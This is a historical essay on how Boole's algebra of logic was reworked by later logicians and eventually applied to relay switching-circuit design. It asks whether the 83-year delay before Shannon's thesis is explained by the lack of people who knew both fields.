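# How Boole's Algebra of Logic Reached Switching-Circuit Design, and How Much Depended on Translators

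## Boole's logic, relay circuits and the claim about translators

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". It grew out of the work of George Boole (1815–1864), an English mathematician who set out to do logic with equations in 1847 and, at greater length, in 1854. In the 1930s a few engineers began to use such an algebra to design electrical circuits made of switches. The best known is Claude Shannon, an American who made the connection in a 1937 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later founded information theory. The algebra still underlies the design of digital hardware.

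People often say that Boole's logic and relay circuits existed for decades before Shannon joined them because nobody happened to know both. In this account, the delay came from the lack of a translator, someone who knows two fields well enough to restate a result of one as a working tool for the other. Testing this historical claim requires some knowledge of both the logic and the circuits.

### Logic as equations

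Boole wanted to explain the mind. *Engineering*, an unsigned page on a website about Boole, traces this ambition to a walk near Lincoln when he was 17, during which he felt God was calling him to the task. He wrote *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic* (1847) quickly and knew it had faults. A professorship in Cork then gave him time to write *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), which made him well known abroad.

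In Boole's algebra, a letter stands for a class of things, and two letters side by side stand for whatever belongs to both classes. If w is the white things and s is the sheep, then ws is the white sheep. The order of the letters doesn't matter, just as in the multiplication of numbers. The white things that are white are just the white things, so ww = w. Among ordinary numbers, only 0 and 1 satisfy this rule.

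Statements now become equations. Havey (2022), in *The Elegant Philosophy of Ones and Zeros*, illustrates the kind of argument that Shannon met in a logic course at the University of Michigan: every archivist holds a college degree, and Sue is an archivist, so Sue must hold one too. Write a for the archivists, d for the degree holders and s for the class whose only member is Sue. If all archivists hold degrees, then picking out the degree holders among the archivists leaves the archivists as they were, so ad = a. In the same way "Sue is an archivist" becomes sa = s. Substitution does the rest:

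sd = (sa)d = s(ad) = sa = s

The result, sd = s, is the equation for "Sue has a degree", and the substitution doesn't depend on what the symbols mean. Havey also gives a fallacious argument, that Bob has a degree and is therefore an archivist. Its premises are ad = a and bd = b, and no substitution turns them into ba = b.

Letters can also stand for whole statements, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This reading fits switches, although Boole's own system had awkward features that later logicians spent decades removing.

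### What a relay does

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current in the magnet's coil pulls a lever that moves metal contacts together or apart. Because that current can come from another circuit, one circuit can control another. A make contact closes when the relay operates, and a break contact opens. According to the University of Auckland's *Computing History Displays*, the magnet was bigger and more expensive than the contacts, so one relay often operated several contacts, closing some and opening others.

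Telephone exchanges used many relays. In a manual exchange, an operator listened to the caller and joined two wires. An automatic exchange has only the dial to work from. It must find a free path among wires that all subscribers share, give the caller a dial tone, count the digits as they arrive in bursts of pulses, and hold the number until the call goes through. The University of Auckland has a block of relays, probably built in Antwerp in the 1920s, that stored a number in this way while the caller dialled it. A relay can store something because one of its own make contacts can feed its coil. A brief pulse operates the relay, and the contact closes a second path for the current. The relay then stays operated after the pulse ends, until another contact breaks that path.

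A circuit with a battery, a lamp and two switches, A and B, shows the connection to logic. If the switches are in series, one after the other on the same wire, current has to pass through both. If they are in parallel, on separate branches that meet again before the lamp, current can take either branch.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp with switches in series | Lamp with switches in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
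| open | open | dark | dark |
| open | closed | dark | lit |
| closed | open | dark | lit |
| closed | closed | lit | lit |

If "closed" and "lit" are read as true, and "open" and "dark" as false, the series column is the table for "A and B", and the parallel column is the table for "A or B", where "or" allows both. A break contact represents "not", because it conducts only while its relay has not operated. Suppose an exchange should ring a telephone only when the caller has finished dialling and the line is not engaged. The ringing circuit then needs a make contact on a relay that operates when dialling is finished, in series with a break contact on a relay that operates when the line is engaged.

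Which connection counts as "and" depends on whether one tracks when the lamp is lit or when it is dark. The series lamp is dark if A or B is open, so tracking darkness makes the series connection an "or". Either convention works if used consistently. Shannon (1940), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, tracked open circuits and wrote a series connection with a plus sign. In a later interview, published by Liversidge (1987) as *Profile of Claude Shannon*, he used the plus sign for the parallel connection.

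The equations could help a relay designer find a circuit with fewer contacts. Suppose a lamp should light when A and B are both closed, and also when A and C are both closed. The obvious circuit has two branches and four contacts. But AB + AC = A(B + C), as in school algebra (the plus sign here means "or"), and the right-hand side describes a circuit with three contacts. That saving is easy to spot by eye, but savings are much harder to see in a network with dozens of contacts. Shannon described the usual method of the time as "cut and try", in which the designer satisfied one requirement, then added contacts for the next, until the circuit did everything it should. This usually worked, but it was slow, seldom gave the simplest circuit, and often left hidden "sneak circuits", paths that let current through where the designer had not meant it to go.

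### The usual story, and a sentence without a source

The usual story runs from Boole's *The Laws of Thought* in 1854 to Shannon's thesis in 1937, a gap of 83 years. Havey gives a strong version of it, in which the thesis changed computing "overnight" and the idea grew from one elective class, Philosophy 33: Introduction to Logic. Shannon took two bachelor's degrees at Michigan in 1936, in electrical engineering and mathematics. He then answered a postcard on a noticeboard and went to MIT to run the differential analyser, a room-sized mechanical computer invented by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The machine had a complicated control circuit full of relays, and Shannon's work on it brought logic and electrical engineering together. *ABC's of Boolean Algebra* (Lytel, 1964) also treats Shannon's work as the point where logic stopped being only an abstract system and entered electronics.

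The figure of 83 years varies with the dates used. Havey dates Shannon's thesis to 1936, and the University of Auckland dates it to 1938. Shannon's department dated it 10 August 1937, the title page carries the year 1940, and a paper drawn from it was published in 1938. Counting from Boole's first book gives 90 years instead. These differences matter little to the argument, which depends only on the wait being long and ending suddenly.

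It matters more whether Shannon himself explained the wait this way. *Engineering* quotes him as saying that "no one else was familiar with both fields at the same time", which is the translator claim, but it gives no source and dates the remark only to "some time later". Nearly the same words appear, also without a source, in a reader's note in the Center for History and New Media's *Remembering Claude Shannon* (2002). There they follow a sentence about information theory, a different achievement from ten years later. An obvious possible source is Liversidge's 1987 interview for the magazine *Omni*. The text in Shannon's collected papers does not contain the sentence, but according to a footnote there, *Omni* printed a slightly different version, which may have included it. Unless an original source is found, the sentence is weak evidence even of what Shannon believed.

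Shannon told Liversidge something similar but less sweeping. He said that he knew symbolic logic from the Michigan course, became interested in the relays in the analyser, and realised that Boolean algebra suited them. He also spoke of "straddling those two fields" all his life, but he meant electrical engineering and mathematics, the subjects of his two MIT degrees. He and Liversidge did not discuss whether anyone else could have made the connection.

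Two other things Shannon said in the same conversation don't fit the popular version well. He told Liversidge that relay engineers all knew that current passes through two contacts in series only if both are closed, and through two in parallel if either is. They were using "and" and "or" in practice but lacked equations to calculate with. He also called the connection itself "trivial, actually, once you make it", and said the harder and more important part was working out how the algebraic expressions fit the ways contacts can be physically connected. If he was right, someone who merely knew both subjects would still have had most of the work to do.

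### Two lags and four conditions

Eighty-three years is the lag from the algebra's publication to its first application to relay circuits. That application came in the mid-1930s, whether one counts Shannon or Akira Nakashima, an engineer in Tokyo who worked independently. The lag to routine use is longer, because it ends only when ordinary designers change their habits and use the algebra as a matter of course. Accounts differ on when that happened. According to *Engineering*, Shannon's ideas spread rapidly in the design of telephone switching. The University of Auckland describes computer engineers who, as late as the 1970s, still preferred circuit diagrams for detailed work and often kept the algebra for the early stages of a design, until design software made the algebra the normal approach. These accounts need not conflict, since one concerns telephone engineers and the other computer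 engineers, but "routine" needs a definition before anyone can put a date on it.

The translator claim picks out a single cause for the delay, and at least three others could have produced it.

One explanation for the 83-year gap is the lack of a usable theory. Boole published in 1854, but the postulates for symbolic logic that Shannon compared with his own came from E. V. Huntington, a much later mathematician. Shannon told Liversidge that he had fetched every book he could find on the subject from the library. If the algebra of 1854 was not yet fit for circuits, logicians spent some of the 83 years making it so.

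Alternatively, perhaps nobody needed Boole's algebra for circuits any earlier. Telegraph lines used relays in Boole's lifetime, but those relays only passed a signal along, so they raised no problem of how to combine contacts. The telephone came in 1876, and automatic exchanges developed mostly in the twentieth century. Even then, small circuits were easy enough to design by eye, so engineers would have needed the algebra only once networks were large enough to make trial and error expensive.

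These two conditions limit how much of the delay a missing translator can explain. Suppose the theory became usable in year T and designers felt a need for it from year N. Before the later of those dates, a translator would have lacked either a usable theory or an audience that needed it. The absence of a translator can therefore account for at most 1937 − max(T, N) years of the delay before the first application. If both dates are 1854, the limit is the full 83 years. If the need began in 1920, a year chosen only for illustration, the limit is 17 years, even if the theory was usable long before. The true figure may be lower still, because need tends to produce translators. A company with an expensive design problem has a reason to hire a mathematician or to let an engineer spend a year on algebra.

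The remaining condition is a channel that reaches practitioners, such as a journal they read, a course they take or an employer who circulates memoranda. This condition is relevant to both lags. Boole's logic reached Shannon through a philosophy elective, and an engineering student who chose another elective could easily have missed it. A master's thesis on a library shelf likewise reaches few relay designers. Shannon told Liversidge that Bush, by then MIT's vice-president and dean of engineering, was impressed by the work and wrote a recommendation to get it published. Much of Shannon's later work had no such help. He found writing up his results painful, and in 1987 he still had a file of unfinished papers.

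## How Boole's system was rebuilt into a usable algebra, 1854 to 1933

The algebra Shannon applied to relays differed from the one Boole published. Burris writes in *Reconstructing Boole's discovery of an algebra of logic* that Boole's system "certainly was not Boolean algebra". The modern version goes back to 1864, when the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons changed the meaning of Boole's plus sign. Other logicians then spent about seventy years refining it. An engineer would have needed only some of these changes before using the algebra.

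### Addition without overlap

Boole's multiplication, including the rule xx = x, survived unchanged, but his addition was a problem. He allowed x + y only when x and y have no members in common. One of his examples in *The Laws of Thought* is that the stars (x) are the suns (y) and the planets (z), or x = y + z. Taking the planets away from the stars leaves the suns, so x − z = y, as in school algebra. The restriction keeps this subtraction valid, because if something were both a sun and a planet, taking away the planets would also remove it from the suns.

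Boole wrote 1 for the universe, 0 for nothing and 1 − x for everything outside x. Because of the rule xx = x, he proposed that logic has the same laws as an algebra whose symbols take only the values 0 and 1, and wrote that "Difference of interpretation will alone divide them". This is already close to an algebra of switches, which also have only two states.

But sums can leave the two values. If x and y are both 1, then x + y is 2. Squaring shows the same problem in general:

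(x + y)² = x + 2xy + y

This equals x + y only if 2xy = 0, which means that the classes don't overlap. Boole knew that people usually say "or" without ruling out "both", so he needed a longer expression for it. The economist Nassau Senior had defined wealth (w) as things that are transferable (t), limited in supply (s), and either productive of pleasure (p) or preventive of pain (r). The obvious translation, w = st(p + r), carries an unwanted extra claim, that nothing transferable and scarce both gives pleasure and prevents pain. Boole therefore wrote

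w = st(p + r(1 − p))

where r(1 − p) stands for the things that prevent pain but give no pleasure. For three alternatives the pattern is x + y(1 − x) + z(1 − x)(1 − y), and it keeps growing. Ten alternatives take 55 letters instead of ten.

In a relay circuit, the expression x + y(1 − x) would describe a make contact on relay x, in parallel with a make contact on y in series with a break contact on x. The break contact is unnecessary, because whenever it opens, the other branch is already conducting. Ordinary algebra turns the expression into x + y − xy, which has the right value in all four cases, but subtracting xy doesn't correspond to any way of connecting contacts.

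### Clean beasts and division by zero

Boole was proudest of a general method for solving a logical equation for any class in it. He illustrated the method with the definition of clean beasts in Jewish law, as those that both divide the hoof and chew the cud. Let x be the clean beasts, y the beasts that divide the hoof and z the beasts that chew the cud. The definition is x = yz. To describe the beasts that chew the cud, Boole solved for z as if the letters were numbers:

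z = x/y

Division has no logical meaning here. Boole had pointed out that zx = zy does not imply x = y, since if z is the class of white things, x and y can have the same white members and differ in the rest. He still expanded the fraction, using a theorem that applies to any expression in x and y. To apply it, he substituted each combination of 1 and 0 for x and y and made each result the coefficient of the matching class.

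| x | y | Class | Value of x/y | Boole's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | xy | 1 | take the whole class |
| 1 | 0 | x(1 − y) | 1/0 | the class must be empty |
| 0 | 1 | (1 − x)y | 0 | take none of it |
| 0 | 0 | (1 − x)(1 − y) | 0/0 | take some, none or all of it |

So the beasts that chew the cud are all the clean beasts, which also divide the hoof, plus an indefinite part of the beasts that are neither clean nor hoof-dividing. The second row adds that no clean beast fails to divide the hoof. Both results follow from the definition and can be checked by common sense, but Boole's derivation is awkward. He settled the meaning of 0/0 from one worked case and an analogy with arithmetic. He defended meaningless intermediate steps in general by pointing to the square root of −1, which mathematicians used in trigonometry without, in his view, being able to interpret it.

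*The Algebra of Logic Tradition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it "quite certain" that Boole did not know why his system worked. The encyclopedia's *George Boole* explains that a satisfactory account came only in 1976, when Theodore Hailperin labelled every member of the universe with a whole number. An ordinary class has only the labels 0 and 1. The sum x + x, which had no meaning for Boole, then puts the label 2 on each member of x. Shannon wrote his thesis 39 years before Hailperin published, so the lack of a justification can't be what kept the algebra out of engineering.

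Boole's expansion theorem, as it stood in 1854, would have been useful to a circuit designer. Given a table showing when a lamp should be lit, the designer could write one term for each lit row and add the terms to get a correct expression. No two rows can hold at once, so the terms never overlap, as Boole's plus sign required. But Boole had no convenient way to shorten the expression into something worth building.

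### Jevons and x + x = x

Jevons wrote to Boole in 1863 while drafting a commentary on Boole's system. Jevons thought it obvious that x + x is just x, since the sheep together with the sheep are the sheep. He predicted that people would come to see Boole's system as a "most remarkable combination of truth and error". Boole replied that x + x = 0 is equivalent to x = 0, but that x + x is not equivalent to x. When Jevons pressed him, Boole answered that if they differed on something so basic, they could hardly agree on anything else.

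The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes Boole's rejection of Jevons's law, x + x = x, to its conflict with ordinary algebra. Subtracting x from both sides gives x = 0, which would make every class empty, so Boole could not accept the law without giving up ordinary algebra. This explanation is more plausible than supposing he had trouble with the idea of an inclusive "or", since he had an expression for it.

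Jevons gave up ordinary algebra. In *Pure Logic* (1864) the plus sign joins any two classes, whether or not they overlap, and subtraction and division disappear. Senior's definition becomes w = st(p + r), and ten alternatives take ten letters. By 1874 Jevons had a list of laws that included A + A = A, A(B + C) = AB + AC and A = AB + Ab, where the small b means "not B". (He had by then replaced the plus sign with a new symbol, apparently to get further away from numbers.) With these laws one can remove a redundant term:

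A + AB = (AB + Ab) + AB = AB + Ab = A

In a circuit, A + AB = A means that a contact A in parallel with a branch containing A and B in series is equivalent to A alone, so two of the three contacts can be removed. Boole could not make this simplification because his arithmetic gives A + AB the value 2 when A and B are both 1. The repair that allowed it came ten years after *The Laws of Thought*, and I think it was the one that mattered for circuit design.

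Jevons's notation was worse than Boole's in one respect, because a small letter can negate a single class but not a whole bracketed expression. Boole could write 1 − (xy) for everything outside xy. By 1880 Jevons knew that another logician, Hugh McColl, used an accent that could negate a bracket, but he still preferred small letters. McColl's accent was better suited to circuit design, since an engineer who wants a circuit that is open exactly when another is closed has to negate whole expressions.

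### Peirce, Schröder and the law that saved a contact

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who in 1886 also suggested doing logic with electrical circuits, arrived at the inclusive plus sign independently in 1867. In 1880 he made a larger change, taking "every A is a B" as the basic relation instead of equality. He also let classes be empty, so that "every A is a B" is true when there are no As. This relation makes redundancy easy to state. If every A is a B, then A + B = B and AB = A. In a circuit, a branch is redundant if some parallel branch conducts whenever it does.

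From this starting point, Peirce defined A + B as the smallest thing that contains both A and B, and AB as the largest thing that both contain. He claimed that A(B + C) = AB + AC follows, but said the proof was too tedious to print. This law saved a contact in the lamp circuit with switches A, B and C. The German mathematician Ernst Schröder asked for the proof, and in 1885 Peirce admitted that he couldn't supply one.

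No such proof exists. One counterexample has five elements: a top, a bottom, and a, b and c in between, none of which contains another. The smallest element containing both b and c is the top, so a(b + c) = a. The largest element inside both a and b is the bottom, as it is for a and c, so ab + ac is the bottom, not a. Schröder published counterexamples, one of them involving 990 identities, and Richard Dedekind produced one with five elements in 1897. Peirce blamed the blunders in his 1880 paper on influenza. He found his lost proof after Schröder's death and sent it to the American mathematician E. V. Huntington in December 1903, but the proof used an extra assumption about "not".

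The dispute was about which assumptions the law depends on. Nobody doubted that it holds for classes. Boole had used it from the beginning, and an engineer could have used it at any point in those 23 years.

Schröder's three-volume *Vorlesungen über die Algebra der Logik*, which began to appear in 1890, collected what the century had produced. The main result of its first volume was Boole's own elimination theorem of 1854. This removes a class from an equation by putting 1 for it, then 0, and multiplying the results. Take Sue the archivist again. "Every archivist has a degree" says that a(1 − d) = 0, and "Sue is an archivist" says that s(1 − a) = 0. Together:

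a(1 − d) + s(1 − a) = 0

With a = 1 the left side is 1 − d, and with a = 0 it is s. The product of these two values must be 0, so s(1 − d) = 0, which means Sue has a degree. With the inclusive plus sign, a reader can combine any number of premises by adding them. Boole usually squared the premises before adding them, so that positive and negative terms could not cancel.

Schröder also changed how the algebra expressed "some". Boole had used a symbol v for an indefinite class and written "all cats are animals" as c = vm, where c stands for cats and m for animals. If "all dogs are animals" is then written as d = vm with the same v, it follows that cats are dogs. Boole was careless about reusing v in his earlier chapters but careful in the last one. Schröder proved that no equation can express "some X is Y" and wrote XY ≠ 0 instead. Logicians needed a way to express "some", but relay designers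 did not, because they specify what a circuit does in every state.

### Books an outsider could use

Alfred North Whitehead's *A Treatise on Universal Algebra* (1898) covered symbolic logic in a separate part, alongside other algebras that don't behave like arithmetic. Whitehead distinguished it from the others by the law a + a = a. The calculations changed little, but mathematicians could now learn them in English as algebra, without a theory of the mind or division by zero.

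Huntington made the algebra easier to apply to new subjects. In 1904 he gave three sets of postulates, showed that all three lead to the same algebra, and proved that within each set no postulate follows from the others. If switches satisfy every postulate in one of these short sets, all the theorems hold for them without new proofs. Boole had claimed a similar transfer between numbers and logic with his rule of 0 and 1, but he had not proved it.

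In 1933 Huntington published three more sets. One contains just three equations, of which two are the familiar rules that order and grouping don't matter in a sum. With an accent for "not", the third is

(a′ + b′)′ + (a′ + b)′ = a

The first bracket equals ab and the second ab′, so the equation means that ab + ab′ = a. It is Jevons's A = AB + Ab, written with only "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins soon guessed that a slightly simpler equation could replace it, and a computer program proved him right in 1996. Work of this kind aimed to base the algebra on fewer or simpler assumptions, and it did not make circuits easier to calculate.

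The standard name, "Boolean algebra", also dates from these years, though its origin is unclear. Huntington credited it to a 1913 paper by Henry Sheffer, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Boole traces it to Peirce and his friends at Harvard.

In 1905 the French philosopher Louis Couturat published *L'algèbre de la logique*, a short textbook that made the rules for simplifying expressions and solving equations accessible to people who would not read Schröder's three volumes. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest mentioned telephone exchanges in his 1910 review of the book. Lydia G. Robinson's English translation appeared in Chicago and London in 1914. Shannon later drew on Whitehead, Huntington and Couturat, so he found the rebuilt algebra in a convenient form when he searched the library.

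### What people did with it in the meantime

Boole applied the algebra himself, so it did not lie unused. He devoted half of *The Laws of Thought* to probability, and he also tested Samuel Clarke's and Spinoza's arguments about the existence of an eternal being. He remarked that in such work, finding out what the premises were was harder than applying the method to them. This may explain much of why the algebra had so few practical users. Everyday arguments have vague premises and need little calculation, whereas a relay network has exact premises and needs long calculation.

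In 1870 Jevons showed the Royal Society a logic machine that resembled a small upright piano. As the user typed premises, the combinations of letters they ruled out disappeared from a display. With three letters, for example, A, B and C and their negatives a, b and c form eight combinations, from ABC to abc. The premise "all A are B" removes AbC and Abc, and "all B are C" removes ABc and aBc. The only remaining combination that contains A is ABC, so all A are C. The machine used rods and levers to handle four letters, and therefore sixteen combinations. It showed that a device whose parts take one of two positions can carry out logic. But four letters are few enough to manage on paper, and Jevons built his machine to perform deductions, not to show that logic could help design machines, which is how the relay designers of the 1930s would use it.

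Most of the later users were mathematicians. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim built on Schröder's work to prove one of the founding results of model theory, the study of the structures in which formal statements are true. In 1920 Thoralf Skolem answered a question of Schröder's with a procedure that decides whether any statement in a certain formal language about classes is true. Norbert Wiener wrote his 1913 Harvard dissertation on Schröder's calculus of relations. He taught at MIT from 1919 and was in daily contact with its electrical engineers, though he worked with them on other kinds of circuit. MIT had therefore employed someone trained in this tradition for eighteen years before Shannon's thesis. This counts against the idea that one person's acquaintance with both fields was enough to connect them.

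Some logicians saw little value in solving logical equations. Peirce was unimpressed by Schröder's general solutions in the calculus of relations, because evaluating one took essentially the same work as checking a guess. Whitehead himself, with Bertrand Russell, replaced equations with a system of axioms and implications in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913). The influential mathematician David Hilbert followed them after the First World War, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the algebra of logic fell out of favour. Telephone networks were growing in the 1920s, but a student of logic was probably less likely to learn to calculate with equations then than in the 1890s.

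### How long the theory took

The answer depends on what "usable" means, and the range is wide.

| Theory counts as usable from | Reason | Years since 1854 | Years left until 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1854 | Boole's two-valued arithmetic | 0 | 83 |
| 1864 | Jevons's inclusive "or" | 10 | 73 |
| 1898 | Whitehead's treatment in English | 44 | 39 |
| 1904 | Huntington's first postulates | 50 | 33 |
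| 1914 | Couturat's textbook in English | 60 | 23 |

There is a good case that Boole's 1854 system was already usable. In 1933 the American mathematician Hassler Whitney showed how to translate the modern algebra back into ordinary arithmetic with 0 and 1, so that people could check an equation without learning special rules. Howard Aiken, who directed Harvard's Computation Laboratory, used such translations in a 1951 book on designing computer circuits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that he preferred Boole's numerical approach to Boolean algebra. The unrepaired system was therefore good enough for at least one expert, although by then he knew that the method worked.

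I would still date the usable algebra to 1864, because engineers would mainly use it to simplify circuits, and Jevons's law makes that easy. The later dates mark gains in rigour and convenience. Couturat's translation in particular made the algebra easier to find, but that concerns how the theory spread, not the theory itself. If 1864 is right, making the theory usable took about ten of the 83 years. Someone who thinks an engineer needed a tidy modern exposition could raise that to 44 or 50, which would still leave more than thirty years to be explained in other ways.

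## The proposals of 1886 and 1910, and why they led nowhere

At least two people noticed before the 1930s that the algebra fits switches. Charles Peirce suggested the connection in a letter of 1886, and Paul Ehrenfest suggested it in a book review of 1910, but relay designers carried on as before. A lack of people who knew both logic and circuits therefore doesn't explain the long wait.

### Peirce's letter to Marquand

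Allan Marquand studied logic under Peirce at Johns Hopkins University and went to Princeton in 1881 to teach it. There he set out to improve Jevons's logic piano. According to *Logic Machines*, a chapter of the book *Computing Before Computers*, he made a crude version in 1881, and his colleague Charles Rockwood built a better one a year later. Rockwood's machine was a box a foot high, worked by rods, levers and catgut, with sixteen pointers on the front, one for each combination of four letters. When a premise ruled out a combination, its pointer dropped from horizontal to vertical, whereas Jevons's machine hid the combination.

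Marquand's design was much easier to enlarge than Jevons's. Baldwin (1901), in *Logical Machine*, worked out what each would need to handle ten letters, which have 1,024 combinations. Jevons's machine would have needed 44 keys and 10,240 printed letters, and Marquand's 22 keys and 124 letters.

On 30 December 1886 Peirce wrote to Marquand, proposing electricity for the machine. Burks (1978), in his review of *The new elements of mathematics*, an edition of Peirce's manuscripts, reports that Peirce suggested relays and showed how to get "and" and "or" from them (series and parallel connections of contacts). Peirce thought it "by no means hopeless" to build a machine for "really very difficult mathematical problems". Burks believes Peirce had seen that relays could succeed where Charles Babbage's mechanical general-purpose computer had failed, partly because mechanical parts were not good enough.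 Peirce certainly knew of Babbage's attempt, but the rest is Burks's inference.

A circuit diagram survives among Marquand's papers. History-Computer's *Charles Peirce and Allan Marquand* dates it to about 1890 and says Peirce may have drawn up the design himself. It has sixteen electromagnets, again one for each combination of four letters, and each magnet has five coils and a spring-loaded pointer. The user would have reset the machine, pressed keys for the first premise, thrown switches to make the magnets hold the result, and entered the next premise.

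Probably nobody built the electrical machine proposed in 1886. History of Information's *Charles Sanders Pierce Recognizes that Logical Operations Could be Carried Out* reports no known evidence of one beyond diagrams, and Baldwin, writing while both Peirce and Marquand were alive, mentioned only "designs" for using electromagnets. Marquand did make a machine out of a hotel annunciator, the panel that shows staff which room has rung, but Baldwin dates it to 1882, four years before Peirce's letter. History-Computer's claim that the two men invented the first electrical logical machine in 1886 therefore rests on a drawing. *Logic Machines* credits Benjamin Burack, a Chicago psychologist, with building such a machine, a battery-powered suitcase of 1936 that checked syllogisms.

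The letter may not even have led to Marquand's grid diagrams for logic. Baldwin dates their publication to October 1881, five years before the letter, although History of Information repeats a claim that the electrical design led Marquand to develop them.

### Circuits for doing logic

The proposal failed partly because the letter was private. Burks quoted it from an edition that appeared in 1976, decades after relay designers had adopted the algebra. But privacy can't be the whole explanation, because Peirce published an article on logical machines in 1887, soon after writing the letter, and did not mention electricity in it. He compared Jevons's machine with Marquand's, suggested replacing pairs of keys with levers, and wanted a version with six letters. Cestari, Gazoni and Nöth (2014) translated the article into Portuguese, with a commentary, in *Tradução comentada de “Máquinas Lógicas”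 de Charles S. Peirce*.

He was interested in how much of thinking a machine could take over. He answered that any relation on which a piece of reasoning depends must also hold between parts of the machine. For the argument "if A then B; if B then C; so if A then C", the machine needs only a connection that makes event B happen whenever event A happens, and another that does the same from B to C. Relays can easily provide these connections. A make contact on relay A feeds the coil of relay B, and a make contact on B feeds the coil of relay C.

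Peirce added that every machine reasons in this sense, insofar as the relations between its parts involve other relations that nobody expressly intended. A sneak circuit is one such unintended relation. But Peirce, like Jevons, wanted machines that reason, whereas a relay designer would have wanted a method for analyzing the machine.

This difference affects which steps in the algebra are useful. Peirce noticed that both machines could go from (A + B)C to AC + BC but not back again, because all they did was display a list of combinations. A machine of this kind with three letters would display the three-contact lamp circuit A(B + C) as

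ABC + ABc + AbC

and a circuit wired directly from that list would have nine contacts. The machines thus performed the step that adds contacts and could not perform the one that saves them. Peirce found this curious, but as a point about syllogisms.

There was also little demand for the machine. John Venn, the Cambridge logician known for his diagrams, objected that logic machines had no practical purpose, because the syllogisms people meet are neither hard enough nor frequent enough to require one. Jevons replied that he found his own machine convenient for his work and his classes. An electrical version would have made these easy problems even easier. Circuit design did not offer Peirce a better use for the idea in 1886, when telephone exchanges still depended on operators.

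Marquand was also a poor person to send the proposal to by 1886. According to the IT History Society's *Allan Marquand*, Princeton's president considered his mathematical way of teaching logic "unorthodox and unCalvinistic", and in 1883 the college offered him a position in art history, which he held for the rest of his life. *Logic Machines* attributes the end of his electrical project to difficulties with the new technology. That may be right about the hardware, but those difficulties would not have stopped anyone from working out an algebra of circuits on paper.

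An electrical version of Jevons's piano did not appear until 1947, when two Harvard undergraduates, William Burkhardt and Theodore Kalin, built one. They used Shannon's algebra to design it, and it handled twelve letters.

### Ehrenfest's review

Ehrenfest, an Austrian physicist, reviewed Couturat's textbook for a Russian scientific journal in 1910. In *Présentation de : Paul Ehrenfest, Compte rendu de Louis Couturat*, an introduction to a French translation of the review, Schlaudt (2011) summarises Ehrenfest's proposal as using symbolic logic to analyse switching circuits. This was more useful to engineers than Peirce's proposal, because Ehrenfest wanted logic to help with circuits and had a real application in telephone exchanges.

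To analyse a circuit is to take one that somebody has already drawn and work out what it does. A small example, which is not Ehrenfest's, shows how the algebra can help. Suppose a lamp has three parallel branches. The first has make contacts on relays A and B. The second has a break contact on A and a make contact on C. The third has make contacts on B and C. With A′ for the break contact, the lamp lights when

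AB + A′C + BC

is true. The third branch looks necessary, since it covers the case where B and C have both operated. But relay A has either operated or not, so BC = ABC + A′BC. The first of these terms adds nothing to AB, and the second adds nothing to A′C. Hence

AB + A′C + BC = AB + A′C

and the designer can remove the third branch, which contains two of the six contacts.

An engineer could find this by trying all eight states of the three relays, but the number of states doubles with each added relay. Ten relays have 1,024 states. Twenty have more than a million, which would take about twelve days to check at one per second. With algebra, the engineer can often avoid checking every state.

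The same example also shows why a suggestion alone was not enough for designers to rely on the algebra. Someone still had to find out when its results were safe to build. A relay takes a moment to move, and its break contact normally opens before its make contact closes. If A operates after B and C have operated, neither of the two remaining branches conducts for an instant. The third branch, which is redundant in the algebra, would have kept the current flowing. The interruption does no harm in a lamp, but it could release a relay that was supposed to hold a dialled digit.

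*Logic Machines* names only the Soviet researcher Victor Shestakov as following up Ehrenfest's review, in 1934, and whether he took the idea from Ehrenfest is a separate question. According to the chapter, Shannon's paper attracted far more attention than the earlier proposals mainly because he wrote in English and his detailed account made the algebra's value for circuit design clear.

The second reason is the stronger one. Engineers who read Russian also did nothing with Ehrenfest's review for 24 years, so language can explain only why American and British engineers missed it. Those who read Russian may not have seen it either, since a telephone engineer has little reason to read reviews of logic textbooks. Even an engineer who saw it and agreed would have had to develop the method.

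### The growth of relay circuits

Demand for such a method grew between the two proposals and Shannon's thesis. In *A History of Computing Research at Bell Laboratories (1937-1975)*, Holbrook and Brown (1982) start the American Bell telephone system's story in 1906, when Edward Molina invented a device called the "relay translator". His invention prompted the work that led to Bell's panel system, a type of automatic exchange. During this work, engineers learned to make relays perform many kinds of tasks that had previously needed an operator.

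Other countries were also moving toward automatic switching. *Lost Generation* (2017) recounts that the Swedish engineer Gotthilf Betulander had an idea for an automatic switching system in 1910, the year of Ehrenfest's review. By 1924 the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson was publishing articles in its English-language review on automatic exchanges in San Sebastián, Christiansund and Shanghai, and a description of its own system's circuits.

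*Lost Generation* describes relays packed by the hundreds and thousands into tall racks at the central offices. One relay model, the type E, came in 3,000 variants with different windings and contacts. By comparison, the first relay calculator at Bell Labs, the telephone system's research company, used 450 relays and ten crossbar switches. Finished in 1939, it could add, subtract, multiply and divide complex numbers.

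An exchange was easier to design than its number of relays suggests, because the same circuits recurred for many lines and an engineer could work on one block at a time. But repetition also made good design more valuable, since removing one contact from a circuit used a thousand times in an exchange eliminated a thousand contacts. A better design method could therefore become more valuable as the network grew, even if each circuit stayed small enough for an experienced designer to manage by eye.

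Designers relied mainly on experience. Holbrook and Brown describe relay design by about 1930 as a sophisticated art that was difficult to teach to novices. This is good evidence that a more teachable method was needed, since a growing telephone company must keep training designers. But they were writing half a century later and contrasted this art with the teachable science that followed Shannon, so hindsight may have led them to exaggerate the difference.

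Bell's engineers were willing to use mathematics and to ask mathematicians for help. In 1928 a design department burdened with complex-number calculations asked the Mathematical Research Department for better methods, but the mathematicians had nothing useful to suggest. For the first crossbar exchange, Clarence Lovell and Linus Kittredge studied how calls would compete for free paths. They used punched cards, desk calculators and moving belts, and clerks carried numbers from one to another.

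These problems were about quantities, so an engineer could see that they were mathematical. The mathematics in arranging contacts is less obvious. A designer who doesn't know that an algebra for it exists has no reason to ask a mathematician, even one in the same company. This is the best evidence here for the translator claim, because it suggests that people who can meet a need don't automatically appear when it arises.

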